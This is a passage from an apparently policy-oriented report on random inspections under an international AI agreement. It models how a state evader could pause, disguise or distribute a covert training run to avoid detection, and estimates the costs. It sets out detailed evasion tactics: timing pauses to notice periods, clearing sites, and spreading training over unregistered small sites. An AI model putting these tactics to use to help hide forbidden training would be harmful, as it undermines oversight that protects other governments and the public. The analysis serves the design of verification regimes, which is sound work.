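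Between penalties and evasion cost, an evader can never lose more on average than p₀ × (G + L), its expected loss from cheating openly. So p₀, the chance of catching an open run, has to exceed the ordinary deterrence threshold however much evasion costs. Above that threshold, evasion cost can make up for a low chance of catching a hidden run.

A high p₀ isn't enough either. In the earlier example of six visits a year, inspectors would have a 98.4 percent chance of discovering an open run but only a 14 percent chance of discovering one that usually paused. If L equals G, the evader would give up only once pausing used up about 72 percent of the gain.

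For AI inspections, p₀ depends on what inspectors can learn about how the chips are used. If they can only count chips, p₀ is close to zero, and random visits would give an evader no reason to pause. If they have a complete and trustworthy activity log, pausing would be useless because the log would show the training anyway. An evader has reason to pause only if inspectors can identify a run in progress but can't reconstruct what the chips did before the visit.

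### What a record of no discoveries can mean

The table applies the same payoffs, with G at 10 and L at 90, to inspections of different strength.

| Chance of discovery: open run / evading run | Evasion cost | Payoff from cheating openly | Payoff from evading | What the evader does | Share of runs discovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% / 5% | 2 | −20 | 3 | evades | 5% |
| 30% / 5% | 8 | −20 | −3 | complies | no runs to discover |
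| 4% / 0% | 2 | 6 | 8 | evades | none |
| 4% / 0% | 8 | 6 | 2 | cheats openly | 4% |
| 0% / 0% | 2 | 10 | 8 | cheats openly | none |

Of the three regimes that never discover anything, one deters the evader completely, one reduces its gain by a fifth, and one has no effect. The regimes that catch evaders are worse than the one that deters completely, because every evader they catch had decided that cheating was worthwhile.

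Arrest counts can mislead in the same way. Langlais (2006) uses a formal model in *Detection avoidance and deterrence* to show that tougher enforcement can reduce arrests even while crime rises, because offenders put more effort into avoiding detection. A fall in discoveries could therefore mean that evaders had given up or had become better at hiding.

Governments would have to estimate p₀ another way. They could stage a mock covert run at a cooperating site, tell the operator not to adapt to visits, and see whether inspectors who hadn't been told about the run noticed it. A second trial, in which the operator tried to escape notice, would give an estimate of p₁ and of the computing time lost. Baker and colleagues include such adversarial testing among the work that AI verification still needs. They also expect that states could evade technical monitoring until the technology improves substantially.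 That is a judgment about p₁, and the monitoring might still be worth having if evading it took up a lot of computing time.

### Heavier penalties and more evasion

The larger L is, the more an evader will give up to avoid being caught. Under the weak inspections, raising L from 90 to 190 would raise the most it would give up from 4 to 8. Above 240, cheating openly would no longer be worthwhile, so it would have to either hide its cheating or comply. Sanchirico calls this the detection avoidance principle. A heavier penalty discourages some violators and gives the rest more reason to cover up. He quotes a US government court brief about the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which it says deleted e-mails and other files at three or more times its usual rate after learning in 2001 of an official inquiry into its client Enron. The Supreme Court later overturned the firm's conviction because of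 faulty jury instructions.

Economists disagree about whether fines should be as high as possible. Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a regulator could save money by inspecting rarely and setting the highest possible fine. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, replied that the highest fine isn't always best, because offenders spend resources avoiding it. Dechenaux and Samuel (2016), in *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections*, compare the two kinds of inspection. In their model, the highest fine is always best with surprise inspections, even though hiding takes resources, but a lower fine may be better when inspections are announced.

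A heavier penalty can also make the remaining violations worse. Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) model companies that fix prices and find that higher fines can lead these companies to hide better and then overcharge customers more. In the model, this happens only where authorities offer leniency to cartel members who confess. An AI evader that had spent heavily on secrecy might similarly decide to train a larger model.

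Sanchirico counts evasion as a pure loss to society, since a company could have used the time and money to make something useful. But in a covert training run, other governments would be glad to see the evader's chips sit idle. Tabbach (2010), in *The Social Desirability of Punishment Avoidance*, argues that the law should sometimes encourage offenders to spend money on avoiding punishment, because that spending can replace more expensive punishments such as imprisonment. Something similar could apply between states, which can't imprison each other and would find sanctions or military threats expensive.

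### Evaders that don't fit the model

In the model, the evader knows p₀ and p₁, but a real evader can act only on what it believes them to be. If it thinks inspectors would discover an open run 30 percent of the time when the true figure is 4 percent, it will behave as if inspections were strong. Kantorowicz-Reznichenko, in *Any Where Any Time*, cites evidence that criminals are more wary when the risk of detection is ambiguous, and proposes randomizing enforcement to exploit this. But in a survey in the same paper, potential violators were largely unaware of policy changes. A government would read an AI agreement more closely than most people read about policing, so it is more likely to misjudge the inspectors' technical skill than to overlook the visits.

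Inspectors might be tempted to keep their abilities vague for this reason, but that would make their clean reports less reassuring to other governments.

Kolokoltsov and colleagues assume that people in a large population copy whoever seems to be doing better, rather than calculate whether to break the rules. That is more plausible for petty crime than for covert training runs. Covert training would have only a few potential evaders, and they would seldom learn how each other's secret projects had turned out.

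An evader could learn about p₀ by letting a run continue through a visit. Suppose it initially believes there is a 50 percent chance that inspectors can recognize the run, and that inspectors who can would notice it half the time. After one uneventful visit, it should lower the chance that they can recognize the run to 33 percent, and after three, to 11 percent. It would then be willing to lose much less training time to the next pause. But an evader that pauses before every visit never tests the inspectors, so it could keep losing training time for years to avoid people who wouldn't have noticed anything.

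In *Dynamic Monitoring* (2026), the risk at the inspected site changes over time in ways the inspector can't see, and the other party adjusts its violations to the monitoring it expects, so the inspector can never learn enough to stop inspecting. An AI inspectorate that cut its visits after several years of finding nothing could remove the deterrent that had been preventing violations.

Large organizations may also give up more to avoid detection than the bound allows. Sanchirico describes employees who write down too little because they don't know which notes could become evidence. They forget what a meeting decided, and someone later has to redo the work. In a covert AI project, the security officer might be punished for a discovery but not for a month's delay. They would then have reason to order a pause at every rumor of a visit, even if the government behind the project would rather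 take the risk. A chief engineer whose career depended on finishing early would be inclined to keep working, so bureaucracy may not always add to the delay.

Some evaders may want the forbidden model so badly that no realistic cost would deter them. If G were 90 and L were 10, with the strong inspections described above, cheating openly would be worth 60 and evading 85 − C. The evader would still prefer evading to cheating openly as long as C was below 25, the same limit as with the original payoffs, because the limit depends only on the sum of G and L. But it would never comply, so inspections could only delay the run or catch it one time in twenty.

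Gan finds a similar limit for rivals of equal ability. If any secret advance would put the cheater decisively ahead, no finite amount of monitoring deters cheating. If the cheater needs a 12-month lead for a decisive advantage, an agreement could last about a year in Gan's example. The terms of an agreement can also reduce G. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers agreements enforced partly through the chips, suggests comparing agreements by how much the first country to defect would improve its chance of winning the AI race. The smaller that improvement is, the less evasion has to cost to deter cheating.

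### Counting a delay twice

Nussim and Tabbach (2009) point out in *Deterrence and avoidance* that an offender can respond to enforcement by turning to lawful activity or by putting more effort into avoidance. The same covert run can't be both deterred and delayed. Suppose that preventing a run is worth 100 to other governments and delaying one is worth 20. If inspections deter six of every ten would-be evaders and delay the other four, the average benefit is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20, or 68, leaving aside any runs that inspectors catch. Adding the full 20 to the 60 from deterrence would give 80, which is too high because it counts delays to runs that never happened.

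An analyst can also easily count a delay twice in the evader's payoff. If finishing four months late makes the model worth 8 to the evader instead of 10, the analyst can either lower G to 8 or add 2 to C. Doing both would make the evader look easier to deter than it is.

A longer run gives inspectors and informants more time to discover it, and p₁ should include that. In Gan's example, monitoring with a 32 percent chance of finding a violation within 12 months would have a 38 percent chance within 15. If pausing lengthens the run by those three months, p₁ should be 38 percent. That figure already includes the extra exposure, so adding "more time for detection" as a separate benefit would count it twice.

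The delay can still give the evader a reason not to start the run and, if the run goes ahead anyway, benefit everyone else. The harm to the evader and the benefit to others may be very different in size. A month's delay might matter little to the evader but a great deal to a government that needed the time to respond.

A heavier penalty raises a similar accounting problem because it makes an evader spend more on hiding. Sanchirico explains that, for small increases in the penalty, this extra spending shouldn't be counted as an additional deterrent. A rational evader already spends up to the point where one more dollar on concealment saves one dollar in expected penalties, so hiding a little more costs as much as it saves. If inspectors would catch the evader 5 percent of the time, adding $1 to the penalty lowers the evader's expected payoff by about 5 cents, and the extra spending on hiding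 doesn't lower it further.

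## What it costs to pause a run for each visit

The examples so far use invented values for C, the evasion cost. We can estimate how much computing time an evader loses by pausing its run whenever inspectors come, because AI companies publish figures on how often their training runs stop and how quickly they restart. Stopping and restarting a large run takes about an hour at most, so nearly all the lost time comes from the days when the chips aren't training.

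### The parts of a stop

Stopping a run loses the work done since its last checkpoint, which is usually a small amount. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that saves a checkpoint every 100 training steps. Each step takes about 20 seconds, so a breakdown loses up to 33 minutes of work, or 17 on average. An evader with some warning of a visit can save a checkpoint just before stopping and lose almost no work.

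Saving more often also adds little time. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, tested a system that saves after every step and found that it slowed training by less than 0.9 percent on up to 16,384 chips. The system keeps the saved copies on the training machines, where an evader presumably wouldn't want inspectors to find them, so the evader's overhead would probably be higher.

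To restart, the operator has to reassign the chips, load the checkpoint and reconnect the chips to each other. Salpekar and colleagues found that reconnecting takes 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The whole restart takes up to 10 minutes with 98,000 chips, partly because the first training step afterward is much slower than usual.

The run then needs time to get back to full speed. The AI developer Reflection trained its Beam model on 6,144 chips and had to restart the run 103 times in 21.9 days. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a median of 9.7 minutes from a failure to the first new step. After that step, the run took 34 minutes to reach 90 percent of its normal speed and 50 minutes to reach 95 percent, so a typical restart took about an hour.

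An evader also loses the time it spends clearing the site of evidence and the time inspectors spend there. It can keep training after the visit is announced, as long as it leaves enough time to clear the site before they arrive. Suppose inspectors give 24 hours' notice and stay for a day. A cautious evader that stopped training at once would lose 49 hours. If it needed only three hours to clear the site and kept training until three hours before the visit, it would lose 28 hours.

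Pausing doesn't seem to harm the model if the checkpoint preserves the full state of the run. Mitra (2026), in *When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?*, found that a small language model trained with such pauses ended up exactly as good as one trained without them. The full state includes the optimizer state, a running record of recent adjustments that helps determine the next one. Discarding it at frequent short pauses made the model about 3 percent worse on a standard measure of how well it predicts text. Mitra tested only small models, but developers of large ones routinely resume from checkpoints.

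### How much work a year of visits costs

Let n be the number of stops in a year and S the length of each stop in days. Let r be the standing overhead, the share of computing that the evader gives up on ordinary days in order to be ready to stop. Then

share of work retained = (1 − r) × (1 − nS/365)

The first factor is how much the chips get done on the days they train, compared with a run that never had to prepare for visits. The second is the share of the year they spend training. The formula leaves out breakdowns, which would happen without inspections too.

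No one has measured r for a covert run. The 2 percent used here is a guess. It is a little over twice what ByteDance lost by saving after every step, to allow for keeping lawful work ready to load. With 12 stops of two days each, the chips are out of use for 24 days, or 6.6 percent of the year. The evader keeps 0.98 × 0.934, or 91.6 percent, of its work and loses 8.4 percent. With 52 stops of three days each, the chips are out of use for 156 days. The evader keeps 0.98 × 0.573, or 56 percent, of its work and loses 44 percent, so a year's work takes about 21 months.

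The table gives the share of work lost for other combinations, with r still at 2 percent.

| Stops a year | 1 hour each | 1 day each | 2 days each | 3 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.1% | 3.6% | 5.2% | 6.8% |
| 12 | 2.1% | 5.2% | 8.4% | 11.7% |
| 26 | 2.3% | 9.0% | 16.0% | 22.9% |
| 52 | 2.6% | 16.0% | 29.9% | 43.9% |

If the evader lost only the hour it takes to restart after each visit, weekly visits would add just 0.6 percentage points to the standing overhead. Only the total number of lost days matters, so longer visits can slow training as much as more frequent ones. The evader would lose 36 days to twelve three-day stops but 26 days to 26 one-day stops, and the longer stops would probably need fewer trips by inspectors.

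These are averages, and a short run could be delayed by much more or much less. If 12 visits are spread at random over a year, there is about a 67 percent chance that none falls during a run that needs 12 days of training. If one does, a two-day stop delays the run by a sixth.

### Large runs already stop several times a day

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) contains the best-known record of interruptions to a training run. Over 54 days on 16,384 chips, Meta's run stopped 466 times, 419 of them unexpectedly. Meta still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training, so the average stop lost less than 17 minutes. A dozen more restarts a year would not visibly slow a run like this, but a two-day stop would take as much time as about 170 of Meta's interruptions.

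More recent runs have mostly done better. Wan and colleagues report that ByteDance kept training for up to 97 percent of a three-month run on 9,600 chips. Salpekar and colleagues report 95 to 97 percent for a Meta run on about 32,000 chips. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) gives 93 percent for Gemini 2.5, which Google trained across several data centers, and 97 percent for the smaller Gemini 1.0. Wan and colleagues also found that 17 percent of incidents on ByteDance's training platform were deliberate stops, mostly to change code or data.

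Reflection's figure for Beam, 77 percent, is much lower, partly because the company used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days. Excluding those days, it would be about 83 percent. The figure reached 92 percent in the last part of the run, after engineers fixed some of the causes of failure.

Very large clusters are harder to keep running. At around 100,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes. If each failure stopped the whole cluster for 10 minutes, only 44 percent of the time would be left for training. They calculate that their new method, which restarts the failed part while the rest keeps training, would raise this to 80 percent. They base this on a short test with 98,000 chips rather than a full training run. Google uses a similar approach and says in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) that it cut the time lost to a local failure from 10 minutes or more to tens of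 seconds.

These methods don't help an evader that has to stop the whole run, but they could help if the run spans several buildings and inspectors visit only one. With four equal buildings, stopping one for two days loses as much computing as stopping all four for half a day. Twelve such stops would lose 3.6 percent of the work instead of 8.4 percent. Inspectors could prevent this by visiting all the linked buildings at once.

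Developers' experience supports the skeptics on one point. Interruptions are routine, and an evader's engineers would need little new skill to cope with them. But the companies' figures come from stops that end as soon as the machines are ready, so they don't cover stops in which an operator has to wait for inspectors to leave.

### What idle chips cost

A chip's rental price is a reasonable measure of what an idle hour costs its owner, who could have rented it out. Prices vary a lot with the contract. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour on October 1, 2026. In August, *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, cited Silicon Data market data that put the price close to $3. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end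 price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reports that a Chinese provider was asking 14.58 yuan an hour in October for a five-year contract, or about $2 at seven yuan to the dollar.

For a site with 10,000 H100s, an idle day would therefore cost between $0.5 million and $1.1 million. Twelve two-day stops a year would cost $12 million to $26 million, and 52 three-day stops would cost $78 million to $168 million. The larger sums would hurt most companies, but they probably wouldn't stop a determined government.

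Chips normally lose value as they age, but in 2026 demand was strong enough to push up rental prices even for old ones. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent in the fall than at the start of the year. This made idle time more expensive, though it would become cheaper again if the shortage ended.

An evader that rented out its chips for lawful work during a visit would have trouble getting the full price, because it could offer them only for a few days at a time and on dates it didn't choose. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 long-term contract at 87,000, 910C first quoted at 66,000* describes two customers looking for H100 servers in September. They offered 90,000 and 100,000 yuan a month per server, both more than the price of a new annual contract, but they wanted the servers for three months.

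The closest existing market for irregular capacity is cloud service that the provider can withdraw at any time. *GoCkpt* (2025) puts the discount for it at 60 to 90 percent. If an evader had to accept the same discount on Nebius's price, it would recover $110,000 to $430,000 of the $1.1 million that an idle day costs. This comparison is rough because the discount predates the 2026 price rises, and because the evader's customers would know that nobody was likely to take the chips back before the inspectors left.

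The formula overstates the loss for a company that has lawful work it can save for the next visit. Pausing the covert run to do that work loses the company hardly any money or time, because the work would otherwise have taken the chips away from the run on another day. A site that spends a third of its year on lawful work could probably fill much of 24 days of visits with it, provided the work can wait for an unknown date. It couldn't fill 156 days of visits, because it has only about 120 days of lawful work.

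### When the notice period is too short

So far, the evader has been able to wait for the announcement before doing anything. This works only if it can clear the site within the notice period. An evader that needs three hours would stop training three hours before the inspectors arrived, whether it got 24 hours' notice or four. If the notice period fell to two hours, it could no longer rely on pausing.

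The evader would then have to pause the run before any announcement or risk inspectors finding it in progress. Pausing in advance doesn't help if a daily lottery decides when inspectors visit, because the run needs the same number of training days however the evader spreads them out, and each of those days is equally risky. With 12 visits on random dates in a year, a run that needs four months of training has less than a 1 percent chance of avoiding them all.

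Pausing in advance makes sense only if the evader can tell when a visit is more likely. For example, if there is one visit in every two-month period, the evader could train only after each visit, until that period ends. It would lose about half its work on average. If it could instead wait for each visit to be announced, it would lose 8.4 percent with 12 two-day stops a year, even though that is twice as many visits.

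An evader that stops whenever inspectors enter the country also loses time when they visit other sites. If the country has five sites that each receive 12 visits a year, the evader has to stop 60 times a year. If each stop lasts two days and none overlap, it loses 120 days a year and 34 percent of its work, even though inspectors visit its own site no more often than before.

These losses are four to six times as large as when the evader can wait, even though inspectors make no extra visits to its site. Shortening the notice period could therefore do far more than adding visits, but only if the period becomes shorter than the time the evader needs.

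It is uncertain how long an evader would need to clear its site before a visit. Wan and colleagues at ByteDance measured about 13 minutes to stop a job on 16,384 chips and start it again from scratch, so the chips can change jobs quickly. But ByteDance wasn't hiding anything, so its figure leaves out everything else an evader would have to do. If all of it took a few hours, an evader could easily finish within the 24 hours' notice in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, or while inspectors travelled openly for most of a day. Inspectors who lived nearby and could enter within an hour would have a much better chance of catching the evader unprepared. The mock covert runs suggested earlier could include a test of how quickly a cooperating operator can clear its site.

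### How often inspectors would have to come

An evader could make up for small losses fairly easily, since offsetting a loss of 8.4 percent would take about 9 percent more chips. Better engineering could also hide the effect. Reflection's repairs to its training system, for example, raised productive time from 73 to 92 percent. The evader would have wanted those improvements anyway, so the inspections would still leave its training slower than it could have been, but neither it nor an observer could easily distinguish that loss from ordinary differences between training runs.

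A 10 percent loss seems a reasonable minimum for affecting the evader's plans, though any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. With r at 2 percent, inspections would have to stop the run for about 30 days a year to cause that loss, in 12 stops of two and a half days, for example, or weekly stops of 14 hours. A 20 percent loss would take 67 days a year, or a little over five and a half days every month, and the evader would need a quarter more chips to offset it.

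Six visits a year, as in the earlier example, would fall well short of this. With two-day stops, an evader would lose 5.2 percent of its work, and more than a third of that loss comes from the guess about standing overhead. If the loss reduced the gain from cheating by the same share, the penalty needed to deter the evader would fall only from 6.1 to 5.7 times the gain. Six short visits with a day's notice would therefore have to be justified almost entirely by what they might detect.

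## What it costs to hide a run or move it elsewhere

An evader that can't clear its site before inspectors arrive has to disguise the run where it is or move it to a site they don't know about. Of the two disguises that Kimpson and colleagues tested, the one that added less computing still nearly doubled the amount needed, which wastes about 48 percent of the chips' work. An evader that paused for three days every week would lose 44 percent. If those figures held for large models, an evader that could pause would choose that over a disguise even if inspectors visited very often, and would consider moving only when pausing no longer worked.

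### A second set of chips

An evader that moves its run has to leave the registered chips behind and find others. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, far more than the roughly 75,000 that the largest run Rahman simulates would need. The draft agreement would require countries to register smuggled chips too, so an evader would have to leave some unregistered from the start or buy them from someone who had.

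Buying them could be expensive. In November 2026, sellers in Shenzhen were asking $3 million to $3.4 million for a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, which summarizes a Washington Post investigation. Equivalent hardware costs $500,000 to $600,000 in the United States. A government with its own chip factories might avoid the markup, but it would have to hide some of their output.

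Rahman points out that many small sites also take more people to run than one data center, and that any of these people could report the project. Suppose one person at each site knows what the chips are for and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of talking. The chance that somebody talks is 3 percent with 34 sites, 46 percent with 625 and 99 percent with 4,700. The real chance per person could be much higher or lower, especially in a state that punishes informants severely.

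### Why distance wastes computing

According to *Agora* (2026), training in a single data center relies on fast connections in a fixed layout, identical chips, and hardware that belongs to the operator and fails only occasionally. An evader with many small sites may have none of these, but slow connections are probably the biggest problem.

In ordinary training, groups of chips hold copies of the same model and combine their adjustments after every batch. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that at 60 megabits per second, a typical home upload speed, each exchange for a model with 671 billion parameters would take about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

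Researchers get around this by having each site train its own copy for many steps before the sites average their results. They also compress what the sites send each other. In one experiment described by Epoch AI, the copies synchronized 500 times less often with only a small loss of quality. But copies that train separately drift apart, and the average of two good sets of parameters may be worse than either. The loss of quality generally grows with the number of sites, and the evader has to do more computing to make up for it.

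### What Rahman's simulation found

Rahman's simulation estimates how much more computing and money this would take. It limits every site to the 16 H100-equivalents that the draft agreement allows without registration, connects the sites at 100 megabits per second, and searches for the cheapest hardware that would complete a given amount of computing within about two years. It then multiplies the losses from synchronizing less often, compressing the exchanges, and letting the copies of the model drift apart. Drift causes the largest loss in most runs. Less frequent synchronization wastes only 2 to 10 percent of the computing, and compression about 1 percent.

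In the table, efficiency is the share of the chips' work that counts toward training, compared with the same work in one cluster.

| Size of run | Sites | Efficiency | Hardware cost | Ideal run in one cluster that would give an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | 0.80 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | 0.37 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 625 | 0.15 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
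| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | 0.39 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Rahman estimates that training across several sites costs about three times as much as training in one cluster at 10²⁵ FLOP. An evader could also accept a longer run instead of paying more. If the run on 34 sites took the full two years, the same chips in one cluster would finish it in about nine months.

Efficiency recovers in the last row because the simulation switches to another way of dividing the work when there are thousands of sites. Rahman says the estimates for this method are particularly sensitive to the assumptions. More cautious assumptions would cut the useful computing at 2,000 sites by 49 percent.

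The last column also includes the loss that arises because a small site can't hold a very large model, so the evader has to train a smaller one on more data than is ideal. The run in the last row costs about 120 times as much as the one in the second row, but by this measure it is worth only about three times as much computing. Rahman considers the measure too pessimistic when the mismatch between model size and data is modest, because developers often choose a smaller model that will be cheaper to use. The mismatch in the last row is not modest, however, since the model gets about 51 times the ideal amount of data for its size.

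These costs are for hardware at ordinary prices and exclude staff and secrecy. If the Shenzhen markup of five to six times applied to all the hardware, the $31 million would become roughly $155 million to $185 million. Faster connections would reduce the cost. Rahman estimates that the hardware for 10²⁵ FLOP would cost $13 million at one gigabit per second, and he doubts governments could keep evaders from getting good internet service. A state could therefore expect distance to raise its costs by less than the threefold figure.

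Rahman derives the two-year limit from the idea that a run shouldn't last so long that a later one, with better chips, methods and funding, would overtake it. At the current pace of progress, the limit would be about four and a half months. He assumes that an agreement would slow progress enough to extend it to 740 days, which would give evaders more time to use an inefficient network. To do the same run in four and a half months, they would need more than five times as many chips.

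### How far the estimates can be trusted

Rahman fitted the main efficiency estimates to experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters and up to 16 copies. The simulation extends these estimates to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times more copies. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half of the draft agreement's cap.

Epoch AI offers a simpler estimate. Spreading training from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting its computing by a factor of 1.5. If that trend continued, 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as one cluster, and 625 sites would need 3.5 times as much. Rahman's efficiency of 0.15 implies 6.6 times for 625 sites. Both estimates draw on experiments that Charles and colleagues published in 2025, so much of the difference probably comes from how they extend the results.

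Some of Rahman's assumptions favor the evader. He assumes, for instance, that the evader has enough good data for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take more text than developers have so far been able to collect from the open web. Repeating the same data would make the model somewhat worse. He also assumes that every site finishes its share of the work on time, though he expects known methods to handle delays.

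But training methods are improving quickly. Rahman's simulation first assumed that sites could compress their exchanges 16-fold. He raised the setting to 150 after Covenant-72B was trained with 146-fold compression and hardly any loss of quality. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) describes a method for dividing long texts among machines. With a model of only 800 million parameters, compression made training over a 300-megabit connection almost as fast as in a data center, whereas training without it was more than 20 times slower.

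Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports that training on eight separate groups of chips matched ordinary training for models of up to 9 billion parameters. The researchers compared scores on text and image tests, which might not reveal a small loss of efficiency. In *SPICE* (2026), Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues let each copy of a model exchange small parts of it with more of the other copies. This limited the loss from adding copies, but they tested it with 32 copies of a 134-million-parameter model.

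Given these results, the penalty for distance will probably shrink, at least for a few dozen sites. If it disappeared, the hardware for a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $10 million instead of $31 million. The evader would still have to buy a second set of chips.

### A limit on memory

MIRI proposed that the draft also limit an unregistered cluster to 1,280 gigabytes of memory. In Rahman's simulation, this reduces the largest model that fits in one site's memory from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. An evader then has to overtrain a small model or split a large one between sites, which wastes computing in another way.

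Rahman's later paper estimates the cost increase at roughly 50 percent for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, less than the near doubling in MIRI's announcement. That would raise the cost from $31 million to about $46 million. Both sources also give a fivefold increase in sites, which may matter more than the extra money. If each site still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an informant, going from 34 sites to 170 would raise the chance of having at least one from 3 to 16 percent.

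The limit would not change the cost of the 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP runs, because the cheapest hardware that Rahman finds for them already fits within it.

### How much of the cost belongs to random visits

Random visits account for only part of the burden of moving a run. An evader leaves the declared site because somebody might see what the chips are doing there, whether through a visit or by other means. It spreads the run over small sites because larger ones have to be registered.

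The table shows how much extra hardware an evader needs for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP under different rules. It assumes that the evader already owns enough chips at a declared site, can't pause in time for a visit, and goes ahead with the run.

| Rules in force | What the evader does | Extra hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Registration, but no check on how chips are used | trains at the declared site | none |
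| Random visits to known sites, but no duty to register others | builds one hidden cluster | about $10 million |
| Registration and random visits | spreads the run over small sites | $31 million |
| Registration and effective continuous monitoring | spreads the run over small sites | $31 million |
| Registration, continuous monitoring and random visits | spreads the run over small sites | $31 million |

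Adding random visits to registration raises the evader's cost by $31 million. Adding them to both registration and effective continuous monitoring doesn't raise it, because the evader would have moved the run anyway. If visits are already in place, adding registration raises the cost by $21 million. These amounts can't be added together, because registration and visits each depend on the other for part of their effect.

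If pausing does work, moving costs far more than staying. An evader facing 12 two-day stops a year at a declared site would lose 8.4 percent of its work. It could offset that loss with about $1 million of extra chips, so it would have no reason to spend $31 million on a hidden network. Random visits can therefore account for part of the cost of moving only when the notice period is too short for a pause and no other monitoring would have driven the evader away.

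An agreement would probably include monitoring besides random inspections. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They don't list random inspections as a separate layer, though inspectors might conduct interviews or check the sensors during a visit. MIRI lists chip registration, whistleblowers and inspections together as ways to expose a hidden network, but doesn't estimate what each contributes.

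The price of unregistered chips also depends mostly on other policies, and it has risen without anyone inspecting data centers for forbidden training runs. In June 2026, Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* reported that the price of Nvidia's B300 system had doubled on the Chinese black market in six months, to about $1.1 million. It attributed the rise to an American crackdown on smuggling and a Chinese customs freeze on chips that the United States had approved for sale. A seller in The Insider's *WP* asked about $3 million for a B300 server during the November visit and said it had cost $2 million two months earlier. Sellers attributed the latest rise to tighter export controls.

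### Driving cheats out of sight

Skeptics can object that making evaders move is a bad outcome, because a declared cluster is at least in a known place, where other governments can watch its power use and demand that the operator switch it off. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes large data centers as an attractive target for regulation because they are easy to detect and belong to a few companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps scaling up, outsiders could lose the ability to physically detect the largest training runs within a decade. Inspections that push evaders toward distributed training might speed up that loss.

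The evader also pays for most of the hardware only once. After its first run, it can use the same chips, on a network that no inspector visits, for another run or to operate the finished model. An evader that stays at a declared site has to keep pausing for as long as visits continue. Moving may therefore be the better investment for an evader that plans several runs.

But at an efficiency of 0.37, every later run wastes as much computing as the first unless methods have improved. The evader also has to keep paying for power and staff, and replace broken or outdated chips through the same illicit channels. Each additional site or purchase is another chance to be discovered. Rahman thinks investigators could easily detect purchases on this scale by a private company in a market economy, but he is less confident about detecting those by states, and he rates whistleblower programs as weak against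 states.

A slower run also has to stay secret for longer. Suppose informants and spies have a 2 percent chance each month of exposing a run at a declared site. Over nine months, the chance of exposure is 17 percent. If the same run takes two years on a hidden network, moving it there makes discovery less likely only if the monthly risk falls below about 0.75 percent. Buying more chips would shorten the run but require more sites.

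Finding one of the sites might not end the run. A site below the registration limit can look lawful, and MIRI acknowledges that its operator could deny doing anything forbidden. Google's method also allows training to continue when some groups of chips drop out. Rahman therefore recommends that inspectors coordinate their visits to the suspected sites. Inspectors would need intelligence to locate these sites, since a lottery among declared sites would never select them.

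The objection is strongest for small runs. In Rahman's simulation, passing the draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP takes two hidden sites and $1.6 million of hardware, and wastes only a fifth of the computing. If inspections pushed such a run off a declared site, it would be harder to find but not much slower. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need thousands of sites and billions of dollars, and other governments would have many more chances to discover it through the people and purchases involved.

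## What weapons inspections, drug enforcement, doping tests and chip smuggling show

Nobody has inspected a data center for a covert training run, so estimates of how much evasion slows training come from simulations and from companies that had nothing to hide. Weapons inspectors, police forces and sports authorities have spent decades looking for cheats, and their records show that cheats often go to great trouble to avoid discovery. It is harder to tell whether this slowed them down, because inspections usually coincided with other pressures, such as sanctions, bombing or scarce supplies.

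### Iraq's buried magnets

Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq was secretly building plants to enrich uranium for a bomb. Its main method used calutrons, machines that separate heavier from lighter uranium atoms with huge magnets, but it was also developing centrifuges. The program had several thousand staff in early 1991 but had produced only micrograms of enriched uranium, according to *Nuclear* (2004), part of the report by the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion.

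In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which required Iraq to declare its nuclear weapons material and gave the IAEA the right to inspect. Iraq's first declaration denied having any such material. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, gives an inspector's account of what followed. The first team arrived in mid-May and found burned records, bombed buildings stripped of equipment, and signs that someone had wrecked some of the buildings further to hide their purpose. As soon as the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs, later identified as calutron magnets, outside the Tuwaitha research center.

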